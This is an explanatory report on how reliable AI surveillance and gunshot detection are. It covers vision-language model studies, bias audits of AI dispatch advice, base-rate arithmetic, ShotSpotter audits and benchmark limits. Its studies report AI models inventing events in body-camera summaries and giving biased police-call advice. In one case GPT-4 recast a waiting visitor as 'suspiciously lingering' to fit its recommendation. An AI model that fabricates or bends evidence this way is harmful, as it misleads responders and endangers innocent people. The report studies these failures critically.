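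The paper describes this as cutting review time by more than 85%. But the figure compares computing time with playback time and leaves out the time a person spends looking at the flagged frames. The researchers also knew which crime to ask about, which a guard watching a live feed doesn't. Asking about all 13 types of incident one at a time would take this model about twice as long as the footage lasts, unless the operator bought more computers.

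To measure errors, the team labelled 5,909 frames by hand. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 25% of the frames in which the incident was recognisable and 6% of those in which it was not. A model that misses three-quarters of the relevant frames can still alert somebody to a fight, because a fight lasts for many frames and one flag is enough. InstructBLIP flagged 95% of the relevant frames but also 82% of the others, so its flags carried almost no information. On 50 videos of ordinary life, InstructBLIP flagged 42% of frames and Qwen2.5-VL fewer than one in a thousand. A buyer can therefore predict little about how a product will behave just from knowing that it contains a vision-language model.

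### Events that are not on the recording

A vision-language model that writes freely can invent a sequence of events, which researchers call a hallucination. A detector that only draws boxes can mark the wrong object, but it can't make this kind of error. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) measured how often models hallucinate with British police body-camera footage.

The researchers compared four systems, each of which listed the events in a recording with start and end times, using 16 types such as handcuffing, Taser use, and stop and search. The systems also transcribed the speech and labelled each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or somebody else. Another AI model then checked whether each reported event appeared in the recording. In a sample of 100 events, this model agreed with human reviewers on 96.

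The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events reported by the best system, which Mustafa and Husain had assembled themselves. The other three systems' rates ranged from 14.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.5% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model that police could run on their own computers. If each event in a summary has a 13.6% chance of being unsupported, and the errors are unrelated, a summary of ten events has a 77% chance of containing at least one unsupported event.

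The best system got 5.7% of the words wrong but missed 27.7% of the utterances or attributed them to the wrong speaker. This is dangerous because accurate wording gives a reader less reason to doubt the transcript than garbled wording would. A reader who checks a threat against the audio will find the words correct and may not notice that a bystander, not the suspect, said them.

The 13.6% includes some events that were not outright inventions, because the judge also counted an event as unsupported if it was only partly supported, uncertain or a duplicate. In the human-checked sample, 10 of the 25 unsupported events were partly supported or uncertain. But the judge may also have missed some inventions. It wrongly accepted one of those 25 events, though the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

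The set contained only 27 recordings, totalling 118 minutes, and 24 of them came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. Mustafa and Husain call it a pilot stress test that does not show operational reliability, and no police force has used their system. They recommend that a person check every output against the footage before it enters a record. That is feasible for an investigator reviewing a recording the next day, but much harder for a guard responding to a live alert. The best system's score for detecting events fell from 63 to 50 out of 100 on the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise, and a guard is most likely to need help when people are shouting.

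### Advice that does not follow from the facts

A model can describe a video correctly and still give bad advice about it. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced. They used 928 Ring home-camera videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared on a neighbourhood app. Paid annotators saw a theft or a break-in in 39% of the videos. The others showed harmless visits, such as somebody waiting at the door or selling something.

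The researchers gave each model up to ten frames and asked whether a crime was happening. In a separate prompt they asked whether somebody should call the police. They repeated each prompt three times.

| Model | Reported a crime | Recommended calling the police | Recommended calling the police when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (answers only) | 0.5% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 39% |
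| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times in five, and the table excludes those refusals. Gemini never identified a crime in the videos but recommended calling the police in nearly half of its answers. These rates imply that about half of Gemini's recommendations, and nearly three in five of Claude's, were for videos that showed no crime.

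The two answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A neighbour might sensibly report a prowler who hasn't yet done anything illegal, and ten small frames may miss the moment when somebody picks up a parcel. But one of GPT-4's pairs of answers is harder to defend. Annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. When asked the crime question, GPT-4 described a person "simply standing near the door, checking or reading some papers". When asked the police question, it described the same person in the same frames as "suspiciously lingering" and going through what looked like somebody else's mail.

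So the change of question affected the description as well as the advice. The prompt asked for a yes or no before a reason, so the model had already produced its "yes" when it described the mail. It may have fitted the description to its recommendation, though a guard would naturally read the description as evidence for that recommendation. Asking for the description first, in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the police, would at least remove this problem.

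Jain and colleagues found that, with other factors equal, the models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police when the footage was shot at night. Gemini also apparently treated leaving at once, as a courier in a hurry might, as more suspicious than stealing a parcel. Compared with a visitor who waited at the door, a visitor who left at once raised Gemini's rate of recommending the police by 32 points, while a thief raised it by 24.

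Darker skin didn't make the models more likely to recommend calling the police. Holding other factors constant, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in neighbourhoods where more of the residents were white. The prompts never mentioned the neighbourhood, so the models may have been responding to how the houses and streets looked. But when a video did show a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighbourhoods (65% of the time) than elsewhere (52%). All the factors together explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' advice.

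Gemini and Claude also gave different answers (yes, no or unclear) for 65% of the videos, though each model was fairly consistent when the researchers repeated the question. The advice a household received would therefore have depended heavily on which company's model its camera used.

Current models may do better on those videos, but personal details can still affect their advice when they have few facts. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on written transcripts of invented emergency calls, with no video. Each model had to assign each call a priority on a five-level scale, from calls that need no officer to rare emergencies that need specialists.

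Each of the 15 calls had two versions that differed in one personal detail. In five calls, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. The remaining five changed a person's gender. Each model responded to every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 outputs across all models.

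In the six calls where violence was in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the personal detail changed the average priority by only 0.015 of a level. In the nine more ambiguous calls, the average change was 0.207, and all changes of half a level or more occurred in this group. The small effect in the violent calls is a point in the models' favour, but it applies to clear emergencies and not to alerts such as one about a man trying car doors.

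The most consistent effect came from a call about a man who left a backpack in a subway station and walked away quickly. In English, nine of the 11 models gave the call a higher priority when it included a sign that he was Muslim. The average rise was 0.385 of a level, equivalent to raising about two calls in five by one level.

Other effects went against the stereotype. Signs that a person loitering near a monument was Muslim lowered the average priority, mainly because of large drops in Claude and DeepSeek. When a caller reported being followed home by a man, describing him as Black lowered the English average by 0.22. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models heavily to avoid racial bias, which might explain why race had the smallest effects overall. If that training also overcorrects, a caller could get a slower response because they accurately described the man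 as Black.

The averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation adds to them, and ambiguous calls probably produce more of it. But random variation can't easily explain why nine of the 11 models moved the same way on the backpack. In the race results, the comparison version contained no racial description, so the effect of "Black" is mixed up with the effect of giving any racial description. A version with a white man would have separated the two.

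The ambiguous calls resemble much of what security cameras record, such as a bag on the floor or a stranger standing about. If a vision-language model mentions a headscarf in its description, that detail could influence a human dispatcher or another model that sets the priority. Guey and colleagues didn't test that combination, but the risk is a reason to leave out personal details that responders don't need. A product can't delete all personal details, because a responder looking for somebody in a crowd needs to know what the person is wearing.

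### Fluent text and false agreement

A detector normally attaches a score to each box it draws. A vision-language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word as it writes, but the message usually contains only the chosen words. Suppose the model gives "trying car doors" a probability of 55% and "closing car doors" 45%. The guard reads the same confident sentence that a split of 99 to 1 would have produced. The sentence can be just as grammatical when the picture is blurred, and a detail such as "red jacket" can make it seem better supported than it is.

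Developers can recover some of this information. Cavasin and colleagues averaged the highest word probabilities in each answer to get a confidence score, which they used to rank flagged frames for a human reviewer. Like a detector's score, it isn't the probability that the answer is right, since a model can assign high probability to the wrong words.

Allowing a model to express doubt helps, but it can also cause the model to miss more relevant frames. When the same team asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the incident, one model, LLaVA, answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames, and those answers raised no alerts. With this wording, LLaVA found only 17% of the relevant frames, compared with an average of 41% across the three wordings the team tried.

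Another possible remedy is to ask a second model and trust the answer if the two agree. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model wrongly reports a theft in 10% of harmless clips and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of them. If both models make errors on the same clips, they will still agree on a theft in 10% of harmless clips, so adding the second model won't reduce false alarms.

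A test in *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) shows how bad the overlap can get. Three small models from different developers answered 178 questions about videos in which something happens that contradicts common expectations. Each question has two possible answers, one that fits the video and one that fits the common expectation.

All three models chose the same wrong answer on 55.6% of these questions. When they agreed on an answer, it was wrong 85.3% of the time, so treating agreement as confirmation would usually have been a mistake. Individually, the models were wrong on between 62% and 84% of the questions. At those rates, if their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong together on between 33% and 44% of the questions. The models were also confident in their wrong answers, giving them average probabilities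 between 0.73 and 0.92. Showing them 16 frames of each video instead of eight made almost no difference.

The likely reason is that the models learned similar expectations from similar material. Most descriptions of men trying car doors at night are about thieves, so a driver in the car park who locks his car and then tries each door to make sure might look like a thief to every model the guard consults. Their agreement would come from this shared learning rather than from independent checks of the scene.

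Ren and Chandra chose these questions to expose shared errors, so the 85% rate doesn't describe everyday footage. When the evidence was clearly visible, unanimous answers were wrong 31% of the time, which is better but still poor for two-option questions. Larger models may do better.

Agreement between models still has some value when people check it against known answers. For each new set of videos, Ren and Chandra labelled half and used them to test whether a score based partly on that agreement predicted correct answers. On the remaining videos in two of the sets, keeping the best-scoring half of the answers cut the error rate by about 6.5 percentage points compared with relying on each model's own confidence. A security firm could do the same with footage from its own site, but it would first have to pay people to label a lot of it.

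### Products that advise guards or speak to people

Several companies sell these abilities to control rooms. Visionplatform.ai offers software that adds "reasoning, context and assisted decision-making" to an existing video system, according to SecurityBrief UK. Security World's *Solink Launches AI Agents For Physical Security* describes an automated perimeter guard that is supposed to understand "context and intent". Intent is part of a message's interpretation, and a camera provides only indirect evidence for it.

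Other products speak directly to the person on camera. Verkada (2026), a maker of security cameras, announced a system that detects behaviour such as loitering and plays a series of spoken warnings. In the company's example, the first warning reminds the person that this is private property. If the person stays, a second addresses them by their clothes ("Hey you, with the red hoodie and backpack"), and a third gives a final warning. The system then raises an alarm, which customers can configure to sound a siren, bring in a live guard who speaks through the loudspeaker, notify staff or send the police.

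There is a good argument for this design. An innocent person who hears a spoken warning can simply leave, and most will suffer only some annoyance, which is much better than an unexpected visit from armed police. A thief who learns that somebody may be watching might also leave before committing a crime.

The weakness is that each step relies on the person's failure to leave. Someone who is deaf, drunk, ill, unable to understand English or waiting for a lift home may stay for reasons unrelated to crime, and the system would escalate in the same way. If the customer has chosen to send the police without bringing in a live guard, nobody may have asked why the person is still there. An earlier product from LVT, which sells mobile camera units, also addresses people by what they are wearing or holding. In its description in SecurityInformed, the company presents it as an advantage that full automation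 "minimizes the necessity of human intervention" in detecting and validating a threat.

The companies publish little about accuracy. Verkada's announcement gives no figures on how often its system misdescribes people, warns the wrong ones or makes intruders leave. Brivo claims "enterprise-grade accuracy" for Eeva without giving a number. Ambient.ai's chief executive told SecurityInformed that its Pulsar model "truly understands and acts", and the company does offer some figures. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Ambient.ai Launches Pulsar Vision-Language Model for Security* repeats the company's claim of up to 95% fewer false alarms, with 80% of alerts resolved in under a minute.

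Cutting false alarms by 95%, from 1,000 a day to 50, would make a site much easier to run. But "up to" suggests that this is the best result any customer has had, and the claim doesn't include the share of real threats that still reach the guard. A filter that deleted 95% of all alerts at random would also cut false alarms by 95%, but it would delete 95% of the alerts about real threats too. Likewise, the speed figure doesn't show whether a guard who closes an alert in under a minute has made the right decision.

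## What one alert is worth: base rates, thresholds and costs

A guard who has a minute to close an alert needs to know how likely the alert is to be correct. This probability is the system's precision. Vendors can't publish one figure for all customers because precision depends on the site as well as the software.

### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the detection rate *d*, which is one minus the miss rate.

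Suppose the system examines *N* cases. Of these, *bN* contain a threat, and *bdN* of them raise a correct alert. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and (1 − *b*)*fN* of them raise a false alarm. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so *N* cancels out:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When threats are very rare, 1 − *b* is almost exactly 1, so half the alerts are correct only if *f* is as small as *bd*. This means the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate.

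Even a very low error rate can produce daily false alarms across a large camera network. Baltimore County has 9,500 cameras. If software checks one frame per second from each camera for ten hours a day, it checks 9,500 × 36,000 = 342 million frames a day. If it wrongly reports a gun in one of every 100 million harmless frames, it produces about 3.4 false alarms a day, or about 616 in a 180-day school year.

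Suppose a real gun appears in one frame a year and the software has a 90% chance of detecting it. Precision is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 616), or about 0.15%, one correct alert in 685. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could raise only one false alert in about 68 billion judgements.

Real frames aren't independent. A gun usually stays in view for several seconds, which gives the software more chances to detect it. Mistakes also come in clusters. A student who holds an umbrella awkwardly for ten seconds may cause ten wrong judgements but only one alert. Even if clustering cut the false alarms by 90%, about 60 a year would remain.

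An error rate of one in 100 million is also generous to the software. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Omnilert's reviewers had already removed 96% of what the software flagged, according to the state's inspector general for education. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the software flagged at least 50,000 images, or about 140 a day over two school years. That is about 40 times the rate in the example.

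### Two schools with the same detector

Suppose two schools install the same detector at their doors. It catches 90% of guns and wrongly flags 1% of people who don't have one. One in 1,000 people who enter School A has a gun, compared with one in 100,000 at School B.

| Per 100,000 entries | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a gun | 100 | 1 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,000 |
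| Precision | 8.3% | 0.09% |

A guard at School A finds a gun about once in 12 alerts, and a guard at School B about once in 1,100. Even an honest recommendation of the product from School A's head may therefore be a poor guide for School B.

An alert multiplies the odds of a gun by *d*/*f*, which is 90 here, whatever the odds were before. Other evidence can multiply them again. Suppose a student also reports a gun, and that such a report is 50 times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't. The probability of a gun then rises to 82% at School A but only to about 4% at School B. This works only if the student saw something for themselves, because a student repeating a rumour about the alert adds no new evidence.

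*How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, an article in The Conversation by Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia, describes two ways developers choose a confidence threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It leaves out the base rate, so it would be the same for both schools. Precision–recall analysis compares precision with the share of threats detected, but it uses the base rate of the test images. If half of those images contained guns, this detector's precision would be 99%.

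### When an alert justifies a response

A low probability can still justify doing something. Let *p* be the probability of a real threat, given the alert and everything else the responder knows. Responding when nothing is wrong costs C(false alarm), and failing to respond to a real threat costs C(miss). The expected cost of responding is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of not responding is *p* × C(miss). Responding is better when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

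*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

This response threshold is a probability, not the confidence score above which the software raises an alert. C(miss) includes only the harm that a response would have prevented.

Suppose a miss causes 10,000 units of harm. A needless bag check causes 1 unit, for a short delay and some embarrassment. A needless armed response causes 500 units, for the fear, the lost lessons and the small chance that an officer shoots someone. The response threshold is then 1 / 10,001, or 0.01%, for the bag check and 500 / 10,500, or 4.8%, for the armed response. An alert at School A, which has an 8.3% chance of being real, justifies either response. An alert at School B, which has a 0.09% chance, justifies checking the bag but not sending armed police.

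A real school can't use invented units to set its thresholds, but an armed response will need stronger evidence than a bag check as long as it does more harm to an innocent person.

 

There is usually an option between sending armed police and doing nothing. At School A a guard can look in the bag first, which is better than calling the police on an 8.3% chance unless those few seconds matter a great deal. A camera alert often comes from a place with no guard nearby, so the easy first step is a second look at the live picture or a call to a teacher who knows the student. Lungu and Johnson point out that doctors accept many false positives when they screen for infectious disease, because a professional then examines each case. Courts likewise require stronger proof when the stakes are higher.

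### Does a missed shooting outweigh any number of false alarms?

Almost nobody wants police to search every student every day without waiting for an alert, so there must be some limit to how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one child's death. Many parents would say there is no limit, but taken literally, that makes C(miss) infinite and the response threshold zero, which would require those daily searches.

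But the limit could be very high. Suppose armed police answer every alert at School B, that they kill someone by mistake once in 20,000 false alarms, and that answering a real alert saves two lives. The school has about 1,100 false alarms for each real alert, and answering them would kill about 0.056 people on average. Counting only deaths, the police should answer every alert. With these numbers, the response threshold is 0.0025%, far below the 4.8% in the earlier example.

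The weak assumption is that answering a real alert saves two lives. For that to happen, the person must intend to fire the gun, the alert must come early enough, and help must arrive in time. If one real alert in 100 meets all three conditions, answering a real alert saves 0.02 lives on average, which is less than the 0.056 lost to false alarms.

So the disagreement is more about how often a response would change the outcome than about how terrible a shooting is. Frequent false alarms may also make staff slower to react to a real one. The objection is most convincing as an argument for quick, low-harm responses to weak alerts, such as having someone check the camera feed.

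### Alert counts from schools and a vendor

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has Evolv's entry scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that they process 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts each morning, or 156 per school. Nearly all are for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next.

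If each check takes 30 seconds, staff across the 27 schools spend a total of 35 hours on checks every morning. Over 180 days that comes to 6,300 hours, in a year when they found nothing.

The precision for that year looks like zero, but the figures don't show whether the scanners work. The district's chief of staff, Allison Perkins-Cohen, thinks they deter students from bringing weapons. If she is right, the scanners lower the base rate, and precision falls with it. Scanners that failed to recognise weapons would also find none, and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's had missed some in schools. To distinguish deterrence from missed detections, the district would need to know how many weapons came in undetected.

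In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached staff, and fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original detections, required calling the police. These figures measure what staff decided, not whether there was a gun. If the software flags a school police officer's pistol, the detection is correct but nobody needs to call the police. Staff can also call the police about an object that turns out to be harmless.

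ZeroEyes gave KTNV figures of about 4,000 alerts and more than 160 apprehensions in 2026, so apprehensions equalled about 4% of alerts. Precision could be lower than that, because police may apprehend someone who has only a replica. It could also be much higher, because officers may find a hunter with a legal rifle and have no reason to hold him, or arrive after a real gunman has left, and several alerts may concern the same person. The company's human reviewers had already approved the 4,000 alerts, so the figure describes the software and the reviewers together.

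### What happened to the unconfirmed gunshots

There are much fuller public records on ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones that the company SoundThinking operates for police. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunshots and estimates where they came from. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording, normally for less than a minute, and decides whether to alert the police. SoundThinking (2026) reports 200,876 published alerts in 2025.

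*The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them. The office gives this as 9.1% of all alerts, but 8,346 had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the share to 10.9%. In the office's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), deputy inspector general Deborah Witzburg said the study was "not about technological accuracy" but about "operational value".

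The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* gives a similar rate, with police confirming a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in the eight months sampled. It includes a full breakdown for June 2023.

| What police recorded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

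Precision was 13% if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95% if all of them were. Critics tend to assume that unconfirmed alerts were false. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute that puts "false-positive rates" above 80% in major cities, which makes sense only if nearly every unconfirmed alert was false.

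SoundThinking (2024) replied to the New York audit that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no shooting. Revolvers don't eject casings, casings can stay inside a car, shooters sometimes pick them up, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company cites a police estimate that people don't report 75% to 80% of gunfire to 911, and it supplied recordings of unconfirmed incidents in which it says anyone can hear the shots. The New York police add that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but they don't track how many.

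These are good reasons not to treat the 771 alerts as false alarms, but they don't show that the alerts were real. The share of alerts that police confirm is roughly the precision multiplied by the share of real shootings for which police find evidence. With 13% of alerts confirmed, precision is 26% if police find evidence after half of real shootings, and 65% if they find it after a fifth.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* claims a false-positive rate of 0.5% across all customers, citing the firm Edgeworth Analytics. If that rate held in New York in June 2023, police found evidence after only about 13% of real shootings, despite having a precise location. Police also classed 5% of that month's alerts as unfounded, ten times the company's rate. One month in one city may be unusual, but the company's figure looks too low. The paper also argues that an alert is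 itself digital evidence of gunfire, which is circular when the question is whether the alert was right.

For the 200,876 alerts in 2025, a 0.5% error rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms. A precision of 13% would mean about 175,000.

### A contract that ignored false alarms

New York's contract measured performance by dividing published alerts by the sum of published alerts, missed shootings and shootings the company wrongly dismissed. The target was 90%. A false alarm counts as a published alert, so it raises the score.

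In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed another five. Its score was 105 / 135, or 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised it to 270 / 300, meeting the 90% target without detecting one more shooting. There is no evidence that the company did this.

The New York City Comptroller later declined to register a renewal of the contract. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* repeats the audit's finding that the contract encourages over-reporting and has no penalty for false alarms. SoundThinking answered that its New York contracts contain strict performance standards and financial penalties. The contracts do contain both, but the penalties in the formula the auditors describe are for missing gunfire.

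### Whether the responses were worth making

Responding to alerts may be worth officers' time even if precision is low. New York officers spent 427 hours on the 818 unconfirmed and unfounded alerts of June 2023, or about three and a half hours for each of the 122 confirmed shootings (double that if two officers went). People had also called 911 about 89 of those shootings. Only the sensors reported the other 33, and the same 427 hours come to about 13 for each of them.

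Thirteen hours of patrol is well worth spending to reach a shooting that nobody reported, provided that the officers achieve something when they arrive. But residents might have reported some of these shootings if there had been no sensors. The Chicago inspector general cites a St. Louis study in which 911 calls about gunshots fell by about 30% after the city installed sensors, possibly because some residents expected the sensors to alert the police.

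The strongest claim for the system is that it saves lives. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that ShotSpotter saved about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago. With about 35,000 alerts a year, that would be one life for about every 420 alerts. If each alert took 32 minutes of patrol time, as unconfirmed alerts did in New York, each life saved would have required about 220 hours of patrol time and about $130,000 of the contract's cost. If the estimate is even roughly right, the system was well worth it even though only 9% of its alerts were confirmed. SoundThinking calls the evaluation independent, but the Crime Lab had helped the police set up and staff the centres that handled the alerts.

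Officer hours don't capture all the harm of a false alert, because an officer who is looking for shell casings can't answer another call. Topper and a co-author used ShotSpotter's staggered rollout across Chicago's police districts to estimate its effect on responses to the most urgent 911 calls. According to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, they found that dispatch became a minute slower and that officers arrived nearly two minutes later. A false gunshot alert can therefore delay help for someone who has been stabbed. It can also affect people near the sensors, since the inspector general found that some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as part of their grounds for stopping or searching someone.

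Police do seem to respond faster to actual gunfire when the sensors report it. The New York auditors measured a gain of 1 minute 38 seconds over 911 calls, and the police say the true gain is larger because callers hesitate before they dial. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* describes a study of Chicago and Kansas City that also found quicker responses but no gain in public safety. This weakens the broader claim that the sensors make neighbourhoods safer, but it doesn't refute the Crime Lab's estimate, which concerns how many victims survive rather than how many crimes occur.

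Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. Response times in the areas that had used it then improved by 4.2 minutes on average, according to a University of Chicago study reported by the Miami Herald (2026). The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that homicides in those areas fell by 32%.

The UChicago Justice Project acknowledges that other factors may have contributed, and the study's author, Robert Vargas, told a city committee he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* points out that top-priority 911 calls far outnumber ShotSpotter alerts, so the alerts probably don't explain most of the change. The figures are evidence against the prediction that deaths would rise without the sensors, but they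 don't show that removing the sensors helped. Chicago still plans to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

The number of arrests resulting from gunshot alerts in Detroit is in dispute. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports that of 5,853 alerts between 2018 and 2022, 798 led police to a firearm and only two led to an arrest. Police are unlikely to have recovered so many guns and arrested almost nobody, so the records probably fail to link many arrests to the alerts that led to them. The study, still under peer review, found no measurable effect on response times, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026).

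At one council meeting, the police chief credited ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, but at another the chief gave the figure as 78. Ramjee and Wong asked the department which was right and had no answer by their deadline. At the time, the council was considering a nine-month, $2.06 million extension.

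## How reliability is tested, and what the tests leave out

Detroit's council had to judge ShotSpotter from records police kept while already responding to its alerts, and those records couldn't show how many arrests had followed. A buyer who tests a system before relying on it can get better evidence by deciding in advance what to count.

Reliability means how often a system misses real events and how often it raises false alarms, for a stated alert threshold, set of cameras and period. A figure without those conditions is hard to use, because a gun detector that works well in a bright corridor in June may do worse in December, when students leave in thick coats as it gets dark.

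Most published figures are benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of videos that researchers share to compare methods. The scores are a fair measure of which method did better on those videos, but a school can't tell from them alone how well a system will work on its own cameras.

### What a benchmark score measures

The usual performance measure for anomaly detectors is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal frame a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that scores frames at random gets about 0.5.

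Suppose three abnormal frames score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each abnormal frame with each normal one gives nine pairs. The abnormal frame scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

An operator who wants to catch all three abnormal frames has to set the threshold at 0.4, which also flags one normal frame in three. On a camera that records ten frames a second, that would be 12,000 false alarms an hour. A threshold of 0.8 produces no false alarms but catches only one abnormal frame in three. The AUC is 0.78 at both thresholds because it summarises every possible threshold, while the operator has to choose one.

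### The same software on another camera

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested how changing the camera affects these scores. The deliberately simple detector used an image model already trained on general pictures to turn each frame into a list of numbers, and it stored the lists for ordinary footage from one place. A new frame's anomaly score was its average difference from the five most similar stored frames.

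The footage came from four public collections. Two show walkways where bikes and carts count as anomalies, one shows a campus avenue where people sometimes run or throw things, and ShanghaiTech covers 13 scenes on another campus. Rashidi tried four image models with every combination of stored footage and test footage, for 64 runs. In each run, Rashidi also set the threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal frames and counted the false alarms, assuming ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour.

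| | Tested on the same collection | Tested on another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.704 | 0.499 |
| Median false-alarm frames per hour | 26,406 | 32,456 |
| Share of normal frames flagged | 73% | 90% |

The median over all 64 runs was 31,931 false-alarm frames an hour, or about nine a second. In a new place, the detector had to flag 90% of the normal frames to catch 90% of the abnormal ones, which is no better than flagging 90% of all frames at random.

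Using a better image model, DINOv2, didn't help. It had the highest score of all on familiar footage (0.901 on one of the walkways) but the lowest average on unfamiliar footage (0.490). Rashidi suggests that it had learned the look of the familiar place in such detail that everything about a new place registered as unusual. Rashidi also tried a quite different scoring rule on three collections, and scores fell by almost the same amount on unfamiliar footage.

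The figure of 31,931 counts frames, not incidents, and security software would normally combine a run of flagged frames into one alert. The software also doesn't need to flag 90% of the abnormal frames to catch an incident. A cyclist who stays in view for ten seconds fills 100 frames, and flagging five of them might be enough, so an operator could set a much higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. Combining frames without raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because the alert would still be on for nine-tenths of all normal footage.

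Rashidi also tested a plain research detector rather than a product. The detector analyses single frames, so it can't measure how fast anyone is moving. Rashidi accepts that methods trained on whole video clips might score differently.

The test also doesn't quite match how companies install these systems. Rashidi writes that surveillance is "the cross-dataset setting by definition", meaning that real cameras are always new to the software. But an installer can run an anomaly detector on a new camera's footage for a few weeks before anyone relies on it. Some of the failure was also unavoidable, because places have different rules. A bike is an anomaly on a walkway that bans bikes, and the software can't learn from footage of that walkway what another campus allows.

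The same-collection results are the fairer guide for a system that has had time to learn its camera. They are still very poor, with false alarms on 73% of normal frames. The audit is weak evidence about any particular product's error rate, but it gives buyers a good reason to ask which cameras a vendor's figures come from. It also suggests that a system could become less reliable if a school moves a camera or repaints a corridor after the software has learned what normal looks like.

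### Late alerts and familiar places

The AUC also does not reflect when an alert comes, which is a weakness for security use. In *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by rearranging a detector's scores within each incident. The AUC stayed at exactly 0.900 whether the highest scores came first or last, although with the highest scores last, a guard would have heard about each incident as it was ending.

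They propose a measure that treats an incident as one event and gives more credit for early detection. If Δ is the share of the event that has already passed, a detection earns

*s* = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−7(2Δ − 1)))

An event earns a credit of 0.999 if the software flags it at the start, 0.97 a quarter of the way through, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.03 after three-quarters. An event that the software never flags earns zero. The full measure combines these credits with precision across all thresholds.

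Two published methods, RTFM and MGFN, had nearly equal AUCs of 0.859 and 0.863 on a collection of crime videos, but on the new measure RTFM scored 0.480 and MGFN 0.761. A buyer who cared about early warning would therefore have a clear reason to prefer MGFN.

The measure is flawed because it judges delay relative to the length of the event. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted 17 seconds. An alert a quarter of the way through would have scored 0.97, even though the student would already have fired about three of his ten shots. In a ten-minute fight, an alert two and a half minutes late would get the same score. A deadline in seconds would serve a school better.

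Benchmarks also depend on people to mark what counts as an incident, and people disagree. Liu and colleagues had new annotators go through the abnormal test videos in three collections. In UCF-Crime, which contains 1,900 surveillance videos from the web, the annotators usually placed the start of an incident within about half a second of each other, but the end varied by nearly six seconds. They also judged at least 30% of the videos originally labelled stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be normal. Someone who carries a T-shirt out of a shop might be a thief or a member of staff, and the footage often doesn't show which, so a detector's score on such videos partly measures how well it matches one person's guess.

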